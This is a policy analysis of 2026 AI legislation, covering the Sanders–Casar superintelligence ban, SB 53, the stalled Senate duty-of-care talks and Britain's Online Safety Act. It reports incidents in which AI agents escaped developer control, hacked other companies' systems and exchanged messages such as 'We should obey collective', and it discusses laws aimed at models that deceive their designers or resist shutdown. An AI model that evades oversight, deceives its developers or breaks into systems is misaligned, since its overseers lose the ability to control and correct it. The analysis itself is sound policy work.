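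The Sanders–Casar ban is also broader than its sponsors' main argument for it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents the bill as a way to stop companies from building "machines humans cannot control". But the bill's test of ability doesn't include control, so it would ban a system that exceeded people in most tasks even if that system obeyed every instruction. People who worry about corporate power might welcome this. It would also spare officials from judging whether a company's claims of control were true.

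### Warning signs that today's models already show

A company can't be sure before training a model whether it will exceed people in most tasks. Sanders and Casar therefore added earlier warning signs, which their bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These are traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the ability to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research;
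- get around restrictions to hack into computers;
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

Nobody would be allowed to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six traits, including inside the company that made it.

Del Schlangen argues in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. He cites the sponsors' press release, in which they said that today's models can "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are among the traits the bill lists. He adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A company could therefore be punished even if it had not meant to build a forbidden system.

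This seems to be a correct reading of the text Schlangen quotes. The item on deception makes the problem worse, because Sherman's office cites research in *Nature* that had already found models capable of deliberate deception. SB 53 handles similar dangers more carefully. It counts only expert-level help with weapons and excludes information easily available elsewhere. Developers have to report deception only if it undermines their controls and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

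The sponsors do not appear to have answered this objection directly. When they introduced the bill, Casar said it would not pause all AI systems and talked about medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. But Schlangen's objection is about the leading general-purpose models, and the bill could ban all of them while still allowing a small program that reads X-rays.

Sanders could reply that the bill deliberately covers today's most advanced models. He told reporters that if company leaders admit they are losing control, it would be "irresponsible" to let them make their products even more advanced. On that view, the sponsors' description of current models explains why the bill is urgent.

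That reply would be consistent, but it fits poorly with the rest of the bill. The pause on advanced AI is meant to end once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and clear rules. Companies could then get a charter and seek approval for their models. If the ban on precursor traits continued after that, very few advanced models might be left to approve.

The September 3 summary suggests a possible solution, which is to have the new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. Developers may be able to train a model to accept being switched off. Removing its ability to speed up AI research without making it worse at programming would be much harder, since much of AI research is programming. Drafters could instead set a minimum level for each trait, but they would need tests that both companies and prosecutors accepted.

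### Where recursive self-improvement appears

Of the laws and bills considered here that have passed, SB 53 comes closest to addressing recursive self-improvement through its rules on internal use, though it never mentions the concept. A company could improve its AI through several generations without releasing any of them. Because SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, a rule that applied only at deployment would not cover those generations.

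Large developers must describe how they review their safety measures before using a model extensively inside the company, and how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they notify the office in writing of another reasonable schedule, according to AGORA's copy of the law.

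These reports could bring evidence of self-improvement to the government early, but only if a company considers self-improvement a catastrophic risk. No rule requires a company to measure how much of its research AI does or how fast its models improve. The summaries are also exempt from the state's public records law. The annual public report that starts in 2027 will cover safety incidents, not the assessments of internal use, so a legislator in Washington would learn little from it about whether AI research was accelerating.

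The Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes closer to naming the concept. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan summarizing, among other things, what testing had revealed about "automated AI development capabilities". The bill sets no limit on those capabilities. Its ban on deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody, but the duty to take part in the program could begin earlier, because a company counts as a developer once it takes steps to start a large training run. The program could give Congress some of the evidence that Chan and colleagues want, although a model's ability to do AI research is different from how fast research is progressing.

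According to Reason, the Sanders–Casar bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it. The bill addresses the idea by banning systems that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The ban depends on what a single system can do and doesn't require a feedback loop in which each system helps build a better one. It would therefore cover a tool that doubled the speed of research once but never led to a better tool. In the doubling model, the bill would prohibit the first speedup whether the ratio was 0.7 or 1.1.

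Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced his own bill within a week. It would temporarily ban "recursive AI", as Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reported. Casar has since suggested a narrower bill on self-improvement alone. Legislators drafting any such ban have to decide how much AI assistance in AI research to prohibit. Companies could easily evade a ban on fully autonomous AI research, Anthropic's strict sense of the term, by having one employee approve each step, but a ban on any AI assistance would cover tools that programmers have used for years.

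A numerical limit would give companies clearer notice of what the law requires and make violations easier to prove. Legislators could, for example, cap the share of a company's research that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic already measures something similar. But companies would measure this share themselves and decide what counted as supervision, which is much less settled than how many operations a training run used.

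| Concept | Legal wording | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | SB 53: a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident by a listed route | Companies must consider large harms before they happen | Harm that accumulates, and any distinction between 51 deaths and extinction |
| Existential risk | Sanders–Casar: a system able to destroy or disempower humanity | Extinction, and survival without power | How likely the disaster is |
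| Loss of control | SB 53: a model evades control, or a loss of control injures someone | AI acting outside its developer's control | Most harmless escapes, and whether people can regain control |
| Loss of control | Hawley–Blumenthal: any of seven kinds of behavior | Resistance to oversight and shutdown, even without injury | Any clear line between a fault and an emergency |
| Scheming | Hawley–Blumenthal: deceiving designers or operators | Nearly all of the researchers' idea | Little, though it is hard to prove |
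| Superintelligence | Hawley–Blumenthal: matches humans in most tasks, works alone and may modify itself beyond control | The link between great ability and danger | The requirement to far exceed humans, and systems that cannot modify themselves |
| Superintelligence | Sanders–Casar: exceeds humans in most tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Both ability and danger | The requirement to exceed humans by a wide margin |
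| Recursive self-improvement | Sanders–Casar: able to automate or greatly accelerate AI research | AI doing the work of AI researchers | The feedback loop and its speed |
| Recursive self-improvement | SB 53: catastrophic risk from internal use | Attention to models that companies never release | Any duty to measure or report how fast research is going |

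## The 2026 superintelligence bill and the Senate safety talks

In September 2026, two groups in Congress responded to the same alarm about AI. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune negotiated a bill on catastrophic risk, while Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. Neither effort had produced a law by early December, but their progress suggests that safety concepts can reach Congress without being presented as arguments about jobs, children or electricity bills.

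### From the incidents to Congress

The alarm began when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic and Meta then reported that some of their models had also escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. Researchers had also used AI to create new viruses. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) describes an August 10 letter in which Sanders cited both developments and asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development. He reminded them that each company had once promised to pause if its systems became too risky to control, and warned that the Senate would act if they didn't.

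On September 3, Sanders and Casar announced their proposed ban. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek one. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and the company's president said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI.

The following week, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned, partly because the people building AI sincerely believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also spoke out. Then leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slowing down, and on September 14, AI-related shares fell around the world.

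| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 4 | Roll Call reports on a House draft on frontier AI |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| August 10 | Sanders asks three companies to pause |
| September 3 | Sanders and Casar announce their ban |
| September 7–13 | Coxon resigns; news of the Senate draft spreads |
| September 14 | Shares fall after company leaders call for a slowdown; President Trump calls the fears a hoax |
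| September 16 | Twenty organizations write to the Senate |
| September 23 | Sanders and Casar unveil the full bill |
| September 29 | Semafor reports that the Senate talks are at a standstill |

### Two versions of the same alarm

The Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking such steps and send government auditors to test their products. The senators were also debating how the government might block an unsafe model, with federal courts hearing any challenge from the company. In return, states would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

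A duty of care avoids the need to define superintelligence. If a company's model disabled its own monitoring, for example, the government would only have to show that a careful developer would have prevented this, not that the model was cleverer than most people. It is harder to decide what counts as reasonable care, and the negotiators did not seem to have settled this. Courts often look at what other companies in an industry do. If no company can reliably control its most advanced models, a court might treat poor control as normal practice, but it could also decide that the whole industry had been careless.

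Such a duty could cover many kinds of harm, including harm from a model that nobody had misused. Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, described the bill more narrowly. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, quotes his post on X about "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, spoke of the greatest risks from AI models and of having government experts test them. Unlike Cruz's description, which suggests a terrorist with a weapon, hers could also cover an AI that escapes control.

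Sanders and Casar put loss of control first. In his office's announcement, Sanders said that "Big Tech companies are losing control of the technology they are developing" and that humanity's future should not depend on "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Casar said superintelligence could endanger Americans' security, freedom and lives, and complained that advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck".

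The announcement also quoted messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another, including "We should obey collective". This was a clever choice because loss of control is usually hard to picture, and the messages appeared to show machines discussing it. The announcement also mentioned that OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to discover the breach, which any voter can recognize as a failure without knowing how a language model works.

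| Element | Senate talks, as Cruz described them | Sanders and Casar |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | AI could contribute to a biological or nuclear catastrophe | People lose control of AI, and many could die |
| Cause | Dangerous abilities, probably in the wrong hands | Companies race to build what they do not understand |
| Responsible party | Unnamed, though developers would have duties | "Big Tech oligarchs" |
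| Remedy | Duty of care, audits, power to block models | Ban, pause, new federal department, international agreements |

Sanders and Casar kept more of the researchers' concept, but Sanders's populism changed the explanation of the problem by blaming the companies' wealthy owners. Many researchers would agree that companies are racing recklessly. They would be less sure that the owners' wealth is the reason, since a publicly owned laboratory could also lose control of its AI.

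The penalties were unusually harsh for a technology bill. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means forced dissolution. The sponsors compared the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

People who shared Sanders's fear disagreed about his remedy. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes supporters inside AI companies, including Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who thought an "existential catastrophe for humanity" was the most likely outcome on the current path. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary. He praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the ban.

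### The national-security frame

Cruz described the Senate bill in a national-security frame. This frame presents the problem as a threat to the country, usually caused by an enemy, and the remedy as staying ahead of that enemy or denying it dangerous technology. It appeals to conservatives who dislike regulation, because even people who want a small government usually want it to defend them. Warnings about weapons of mass destruction also appealed to Trump voters in the American message test. Cruz himself had apparently opposed AI oversight at an earlier hearing, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

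Some safety researchers chose this frame deliberately. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that governments should view AI "through a national security lens". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Their paper describes threats from rival states, terrorists and other rogue actors, and AI systems that escape human control. It also covers recursive self-improvement, which it calls "intelligence recursion".

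The frame can include loss of control, which one of the paper's arguments links to ordinary geopolitics. A country that rushes to get ahead may dominate the others if it keeps control of its AI, and it puts them all in danger if it doesn't. Either way, its rivals have a reason to sabotage the project. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of sabotage could deter reckless projects, much as the threat of retaliation deters a nuclear attack. Even a government that cared only about its own survival could follow this reasoning.

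Politicians find threats from enemies much easier to use, because security agencies already know what to do about them. Officials can track advanced chips, protect a model's files from theft, and stop a chatbot from helping to make a pathogen. These measures rest on the assumption that the model is safe with its developer, so they would have little effect on a model that deceived the company that built it, even if it ran in a locked American data center where every employee was loyal.

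The frame also gives opponents of regulation an argument. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China". Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". This treats superintelligence as the prize in a contest and assumes that the winner can control it, although the researchers think it may be impossible for anyone to control.

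Other members used national security to argue for more caution. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, called for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want frontier models to have a kill switch, and their bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. This would give a security agency a way to respond if humans lost control of a model, provided the switch still worked then.

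A security agency would probably also work in secret. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants the Commerce Department to oversee frontier AI so that the work happens "out in the open" rather than inside what she called the national security apparatus. Secrecy is sensible for a test of whether a model can design a weapon, but it makes less sense for evidence about how fast AI is improving itself, which legislators and voters need to judge the risk.

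### The coalition letter

Child-safety groups and existential-risk groups made a joint demand in a letter to the Senate's leaders on September 16, while the Senate talks were still going on. The letter, from 20 organizations and five individuals, was published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). It warned that the most advanced AI systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity".

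The signatories included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's political arm. The child-safety group Common Sense Media also signed, as did Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Alex Bores, the New York legislator whom the AI industry had spent millions to defeat, was one of the five individuals who signed.

They asked for binding government standards, independent audits before companies use models internally or release them, and freedom for states to pass stronger laws. Child safety is not among the letter's minimum demands. It comes up near the end, where extra protections from chatbots are listed among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". Existential risk appears in the second paragraph, even though groups that usually campaign for children signed the letter.

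Their willingness is less surprising given that the groups blamed AI companies, writing that they had repeatedly broken the public's trust "by releasing products that endanger users" and that technology companies should not set their own safety rules. A parent angry about a chatbot and a researcher worried about extinction can both agree with this. Both also had a practical reason to oppose preemption, because a weak federal law could override state laws on either subject. The letter is good evidence that a coalition could form around explicitly named existential risk, but it doesn't show how much each group would lobby if Congress offered only a strong child-safety law.

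### Why the Senate talks stalled

The negotiators agreed more about the danger than about how to respond to it. Thune said in a September 23 interview that "the threats are real", although he also thought some people were fearmongering (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). He named two main disagreements with Democrats. The bill's language let companies choose whether to have their models tested before release, while Democrats wanted to make testing compulsory. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, also wanted the Commerce Department to have the power to write rules, which Thune worried would give the executive branch too much power.

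Cantwell's support mattered because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Klobuchar was trying to recruit her as a cosponsor, but *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) had already reported that Cantwell was airing her concerns on X. She opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard and called for independent testing. A senator could believe everything Coxon had said and still reject the draft for Cantwell's reasons.

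Disagreements with Anthropic may also have delayed the talks. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, a summary of reporting by Punchbowl News, attributes a pause to them. Anthropic reportedly wanted the bill to require companies to disclose risks publicly, and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek court orders. From a safety researcher's point of view, the disclosure requirement would have strengthened the bill, but meeting Anthropic's objection would probably have weakened it. The summary is undated, so it's unclear whether this dispute contributed to the September standstill or came later.

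Trump and Johnson disputed the danger itself. Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax and said the government already had enough power over the companies. In a post that Solender links to, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt it. He was suspicious of the leaders' warnings because they went against the leaders' own interests, which ControlAI's briefers treat as a reason to believe such warnings.

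Thune thought Trump was "not really dug in" and mainly disliked the public panic. But Trump had suggested that he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules, which gave Republican senators little reason to take a difficult vote. Johnson said companies could regulate themselves and signaled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that lasted until after the midterms.

On September 9, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, wrote, "The AI policy window is open, for now." A week later, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window to act before the midterms was essentially shut. Both used Kingdon's metaphor, and his theory fits the episode well. A problem had drawn wide attention and specialists had bills ready, but the political conditions for passing them were not in place.

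*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said he was "frustrated" that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress.

### What moved Congress

LaCasse (2026) wrote that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the Senate bill. The resignation probably made the bill more urgent, but it can't explain where the bill came from, because Thune and Klobuchar had advanced similar legislation out of committee in the previous Congress. Companies and advocacy groups were already giving congressional staff comments on the new draft when Gold reported on it, within days of the resignation. Sanders and Casar had also announced their ban before Coxon resigned.

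The July attack is a more plausible cause of the ban. Sanders cited the summer's incidents in both his August letter and his September announcement, and Hawley and Blumenthal also used them to argue for their testing bill. But Sanders had warned about superintelligence the previous December, so he may have used the incidents to argue for something he already wanted. The attack also can't explain the House draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, which Roll Call (2026) covered on June 4, before the attack. According to Raw Story, Congress had started paying more attention to AI even earlier, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking abilities.

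Briefings are harder to assess because they happen in private. ControlAI and other groups had been meeting members of Congress and their staff since before the summer. Steady briefing should raise interest gradually, so it doesn't explain a sudden jump in September, but it may explain why some members understood the alarm when it came. Company leaders also held private conversations. Amodei of Anthropic phoned Thune to discuss AI safety before his latest public warning, so a timeline of public events can show the wrong order of influence.

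The coming elections gave members another reason to speak. Voters were angry about data centers and worried about jobs, and several possible presidential candidates released AI plans in September. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reported that progressives wanted those candidates to prioritize the ban. Electoral pressure explains why politicians would want to talk about AI, but it explains less well why they chose superintelligence, since electricity bills would have been a safer subject.

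Dates can rule out some causes, since nothing that happened in September can have produced a draft in June, but they can't separate the effects of causes that occurred together. The September surge coincided with Congress's return from its summer break, so some of it may have been a delayed response to events in July. A better test would compare offices that advocates had briefed before July with similar offices they had not, and count how many in each group later backed a safety bill. The organizations that gave the briefings have most of the data needed for this comparison.

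My best guess would be a mixture, with the incidents and insiders' warnings creating the urgency and earlier work supplying the bills.

### After the midterms

Casar returned to the subject three days after the November 3 elections, posting "Ban RSI" on X without explaining the abbreviation, which stands for recursive self-improvement. The day before, according to Reason, the nonprofit evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in the company's own research.

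That estimate gave legislators a number to quote, which they had lacked. It shows that AI is speeding up AI research, but not whether each round of improvement will take less time than the last.

Casar explained the idea at more length on *Machine Gods*, an NPR podcast. He said Congress could not let self-improvement continue "unabated" until people had better control of the situation. He proposed a "skinny bill" on this alone, which he thought might attract Republicans. In September, he and Sanders had spoken more plainly of models that "automate research to build smarter AI". That description is easy to understand, but like their bill, it leaves out the feedback loop.

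Khanna had already gone further, citing a "civilizational extinction risk" when he announced his plan for a temporary ban on recursive AI, Common Dreams reported in late September. Researchers had wondered for years whether a member of Congress could safely say such a thing.

The Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass from the start in a Republican-controlled Congress. It had not become law by early December, when Sanders was still urging colleagues to adopt a pause and a ban. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that he had by then declared AI a national emergency. It also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. The poll shows overwhelming support for some kind of action, but "guardrails" could mean anything from a warning label to a ban on superintelligence.

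Hashim and colleagues described three serious frontier AI bills on December 4, and the Senate negotiators' bill was not among them. Cantwell had released her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Anthropic had also circulated a draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's bill might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

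Unlike the Senate draft, the three December bills would not override stronger state laws. Trahan's original draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, and Americans for Responsible Innovation had run advertisements against it in her home state. She dropped the provision from her revised bill. She also lost Obernolte as a formal cosponsor, at least for the time being.

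The White House had also acted, despite Trump's talk of a hoax. Its SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. A bill by Senator Adam Schiff would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalize the administration's existing approach. Without a law, a president could abandon that approach at any time.

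The draft SAFE AI Act, from two House Democrats and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, deals most directly with recursive self-improvement. It would let the Commerce Department's AI testing center limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development. Those powers closely match what Chan and colleagues recommended. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, slightly longer than the 17 months or so that nine doublings take in Chan and colleagues' example of fully automated research.

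## Whether pressure over everyday harms produces safeguards against catastrophe

Few voters have asked for the powers in the draft SAFE AI Act. Those who put pressure on politicians in 2026 mostly wanted lower electricity bills, safer chatbots or secure jobs. Some campaigners hope that this pressure will lead to safeguards against catastrophe anyway. Their argument, much of which comes from Trippenbach and colleagues, has four steps:

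1. Everyday harms make AI more salient.
2. Salience creates demand for policy.
3. Demand produces institutions, such as a regulator with legal powers.
4. Those institutions can later deal with catastrophic risks.

The argument fails if any of its four steps fails, so a campaign can go very well at the start and still do nothing to prevent catastrophe. If each step had, to use an invented figure, a three-in-four chance of following from the one before, all four would happen about a third of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). That might still be better than the alternatives.

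### From attention to demand

There is good evidence that everyday harms attract attention. The suicide stories of August 2025 led people to search for "AI regulation", which few had done after the 2023 statement on extinction or Britain's AI Safety Summit. Trippenbach and colleagues partly attribute this to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. But this habit makes only similar dangers seem more likely, so someone who can easily picture a teenager confiding in a chatbot has no new reason to worry about an AI that helps to build its successor.

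Demand for policy can be just as specific. Trippenbach and colleagues list *Blackfish*, a 2013 documentary about captive orcas, among the films that mobilized the public. In 2016, SeaWorld stopped breeding orcas and California banned the practice, but neither decision covered other animals. Similarly, opposition to data centers grew quickly in 2026 without raising the share of Americans who wanted more regulation of AI.

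Trippenbach and colleagues also cite research that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with changing policy since 1945. The figure shows that campaigns can work, but not how often they do, because it includes only groups that succeeded.

### Britain's Online Safety Act

Some campaigners see Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 as proof that one kind of harm can lead to a broad law. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, took her own life in November 2017 after viewing material about suicide and self-harm online. A coroner concluded in 2022 that she died while suffering from the "negative effects of online content", according to the BBC's *Molly Russell*. Under the Act, the communications regulator Ofcom now oversees how social media and search companies deal with illegal content, including terrorism and child abuse, and how they protect children from other harmful material.

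The dates don't fit this story well. The Conservatives promised in their 2017 manifesto to make Britain the safest place in the world to be online, and the government's first consultation paper came out before Molly died, as a University of Oxford (2023) commentary points out. In 2018, the law professor Lorna Woods and William Perrin, a former adviser to Tony Blair, proposed a duty of care for social media companies. They had sketched the idea on a sandwich packet, according to the University of Essex's *Tackling online harms*, and the *Daily Telegraph* soon campaigned for it. Molly's father did not speak publicly about Instagram until January 2019. The law firm Leigh Day's *Molly Russell coroner calls on social media companies to take action* (2022) reports that the coroner asked the government to consider an independent regulator, but Parliament was already considering a bill to give Ofcom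 that role.

Campaigners can easily get this order wrong because stories of a victim inspiring a law are so memorable. San Francisco banned its city agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019. Eight months later, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a facial recognition system misidentified him. Yet *Where is the AI safety movement?*, an article in Waging Nonviolence by a writer from Social Change Lab, says that activists who rallied around his arrest forced cities like San Francisco to ban the technology.

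The process that led to the Act had begun independently of Molly's death, but her death still mattered. Her family's campaign probably helped keep the bill alive through years of delay, and the Act helps bereaved parents get access to their child's data.

The law became broad mainly because many groups wanted something from it. In *The Emergence of Platform Regulation in the UK*, Martin Kretschmer and two colleagues identified more than 80 distinct harms targeted for regulation in eight official reports from September 2018 to February 2020. Disinformation and violent extremism alarmed Parliament, while newspapers wanted redress for revenue they had lost to the platforms.

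A duty of care could accommodate many of these demands because it requires companies to look for risks in their own services and reduce them. Campaigners could ask for another harm to be covered without redesigning the whole law. Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2023), in *It's (nearly) here*, list fraud, scam adverts and violence against women among the subjects on which their work with civil society groups changed the bill. For advocates who want a law to cover more harms over time, including a general duty like this may matter more than which harm inspires the law.

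The bill's breadth also caused problems. CREATe, the research center that published a summary of Kretschmer's study, called the result "262 pages of impenetrable legislation". Kretschmer and his colleagues thought that a "moral panic" over a growing list of harms had distracted people from how regulators would monitor or prevent them. Some harms still got little attention. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, complained to PoliticsHome that the bill did not deal adequately with misinformation.

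The law took six years even though public demand persisted. For *Regulatory capacity capture*, Neudert (2023) interviewed 34 people from government, industry and civil society and found that the government had less information, money and expertise than the platforms it wanted to regulate. Covid, changes of government and a dispute over encryption also caused delays. The shortage of information would probably be worse for frontier AI, because the companies hold much of the relevant evidence and their models change quickly.

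### The extension to chatbots

Extending the Act to chatbots is the best test of whether such a law can grow to cover new technology, and that work is unfinished. ChatGPT came out 11 months before the Act became law, but the Act does not cover a chatbot that talks only to its user, does not search multiple websites or databases and cannot generate pornography, as Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains. In early 2026, Ofcom could therefore investigate the social network X over sexualized images made by Grok, but it decided against investigating xAI, the company behind the standalone Grok app, CREATe reported.

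In March 2026, the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to the law firm RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. Because the proposal covered development as well as supply, it might have applied to some models before their release, which is rare for child-safety laws. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, and the Crime and Policing Act gave it the power to do so that April.

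That power lets ministers add rules that Parliament can accept or reject but not amend. Woods, who helped design the original law, told Tech Policy Press that the change amounted to adding "a third of the Online Safety Act". Campaigners who want a law to keep growing need flexible powers like this, but ministers can also use them for other purposes or leave them unused.

On December 8, 2026, the government opened a consultation on how it should use the power. *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026) says the consultation covers chatbots, image generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. Regulations are due in 2027. Providers would have to assess the risk that their service produces illegal content, and Ofcom could fine those that broke the rules up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever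 was greater. But a company that used a dangerous model only for its own research would not be offering anyone a service, and an AI that designs a better AI is not producing illegal content.

Nine years after Molly's death, the British rules cover many kinds of content and will soon cover more kinds of product, but they still do not cover what AI companies do before they have a product to offer.

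By contrast, in 2023 the British government created what is now the AI Security Institute after warnings about frontier AI had reached the prime minister but before AI ranked high among voters' concerns. Setting up the institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, took months, while Ofcom's powers took years to obtain. But the institute began without legal power to make companies cooperate, and Ofcom's powers are much stronger.

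### When pressure produces less

Pressure over children's online safety has achieved less in the US Congress. In February 2026, a memorial in Los Angeles used large replica smartphones to display the faces of 50 children who had died because of online harm (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). That June, the House passed a package on children's online safety by 267 to 117. But *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the package left out the duty of care that senators considered essential. The House responded to the same concern as Parliament, but without the kind of general duty that had helped the British law to grow. In November, senators were still looking for a way to pass online safety measures.

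Gun control is a more discouraging example. After a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun sales. A bill to expand the checks got 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate, and Congress did not pass a major gun law until 2022, and that one was narrower. This shows that a large majority can want a law for years without getting it if the opponents are better organized or care more. The comparison may be too pessimistic for AI, which has no equivalent of the Second Amendment, and each party is still divided over it.

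### What the usual remedies would do

Even if a campaign over everyday harms wins a law, that law may not protect against catastrophe. Researchers worry about dangerous models that companies use only internally, and about AI that speeds up AI research. Most remedies for everyday harms would do little about either.

| Remedy | Would it reveal these dangers? | Would it restrain them? |
|---|---|---|
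| Age checks | No | No |
| Retraining for workers | No | No |
| Electricity-rate rules | Only how much power a site wants | Barely, by raising costs |
| Limits on data center construction | Only the size and place of new sites | Partly, by making computing power scarce |
| Antitrust action | Possibly, through internal documents | Unclear, and it could make a race worse |

Age checks control who can use a product, so they do nothing about a model that has no outside users. Retraining helps people whose employers have adopted AI, but a government could run an excellent program without learning anything about what happens inside an AI company.

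Electricity-rate rules could incidentally help slightly in preventing catastrophe, because a utility has to know how much power a data center wants. Officials can infer from a request for a gigawatt that someone is planning a large project, but not what the computers will do, since training a dangerous model may take as much power as answering homework questions. And if better software speeds up AI research, electricity use may hardly change.

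Limits on construction would probably help the most of the five, since AI research needs computing power for experiments. But a company can also shift computing power from its customers to research. If it uses 60% of its computers to serve customers and 40% for research, it could halve the customers' share and raise the research share to 70%, an increase of three-quarters, even while a moratorium stops it from expanding. It would lose revenue, so it would do this only if it expected a great deal from the research, which is the situation that most worries safety researchers.

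Antitrust investigators can demand internal documents and might find evidence of a dangerous model. But they would be looking for unfair competition, and might not recognize the evidence or be free to share it. Antitrust law could also hinder safety, because competitors who agree to limit their output usually break the law. Companies that wanted to slow down together might therefore need the government's permission.

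Other remedies for everyday harms are easier to adapt. Risk assessments before release, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers could all apply to models that only a company's employees use, if legislators defined the duties broadly enough. A child-safety campaigner who also worried about catastrophe would have reason to prefer a risk assessment to an age check, and could ask for the assessment to cover these internal models.

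### The case for stating the danger plainly

Some advocates think it is better to ask directly for what they want. If they want audits of companies that are automating AI research, a campaign for those audits has fewer steps that can fail than a campaign about chatbots.

Softening a warning can also mislead people about how serious the danger is. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats difficulty in communicating about existential risk as a type of risk. It cites an argument that climate scientists may systematically underreport their estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. If AI researchers do the same, legislators who trust them will underestimate the danger.

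Some evidence suggests that people respond to a direct explanation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a talk and discussion at Harvard. The median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and afterwards 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who knew less about the subject beforehand tended to change their estimates more. But the audience had chosen to attend and was already unusually worried, and the survey measured only people's beliefs, not whether they acted on them.

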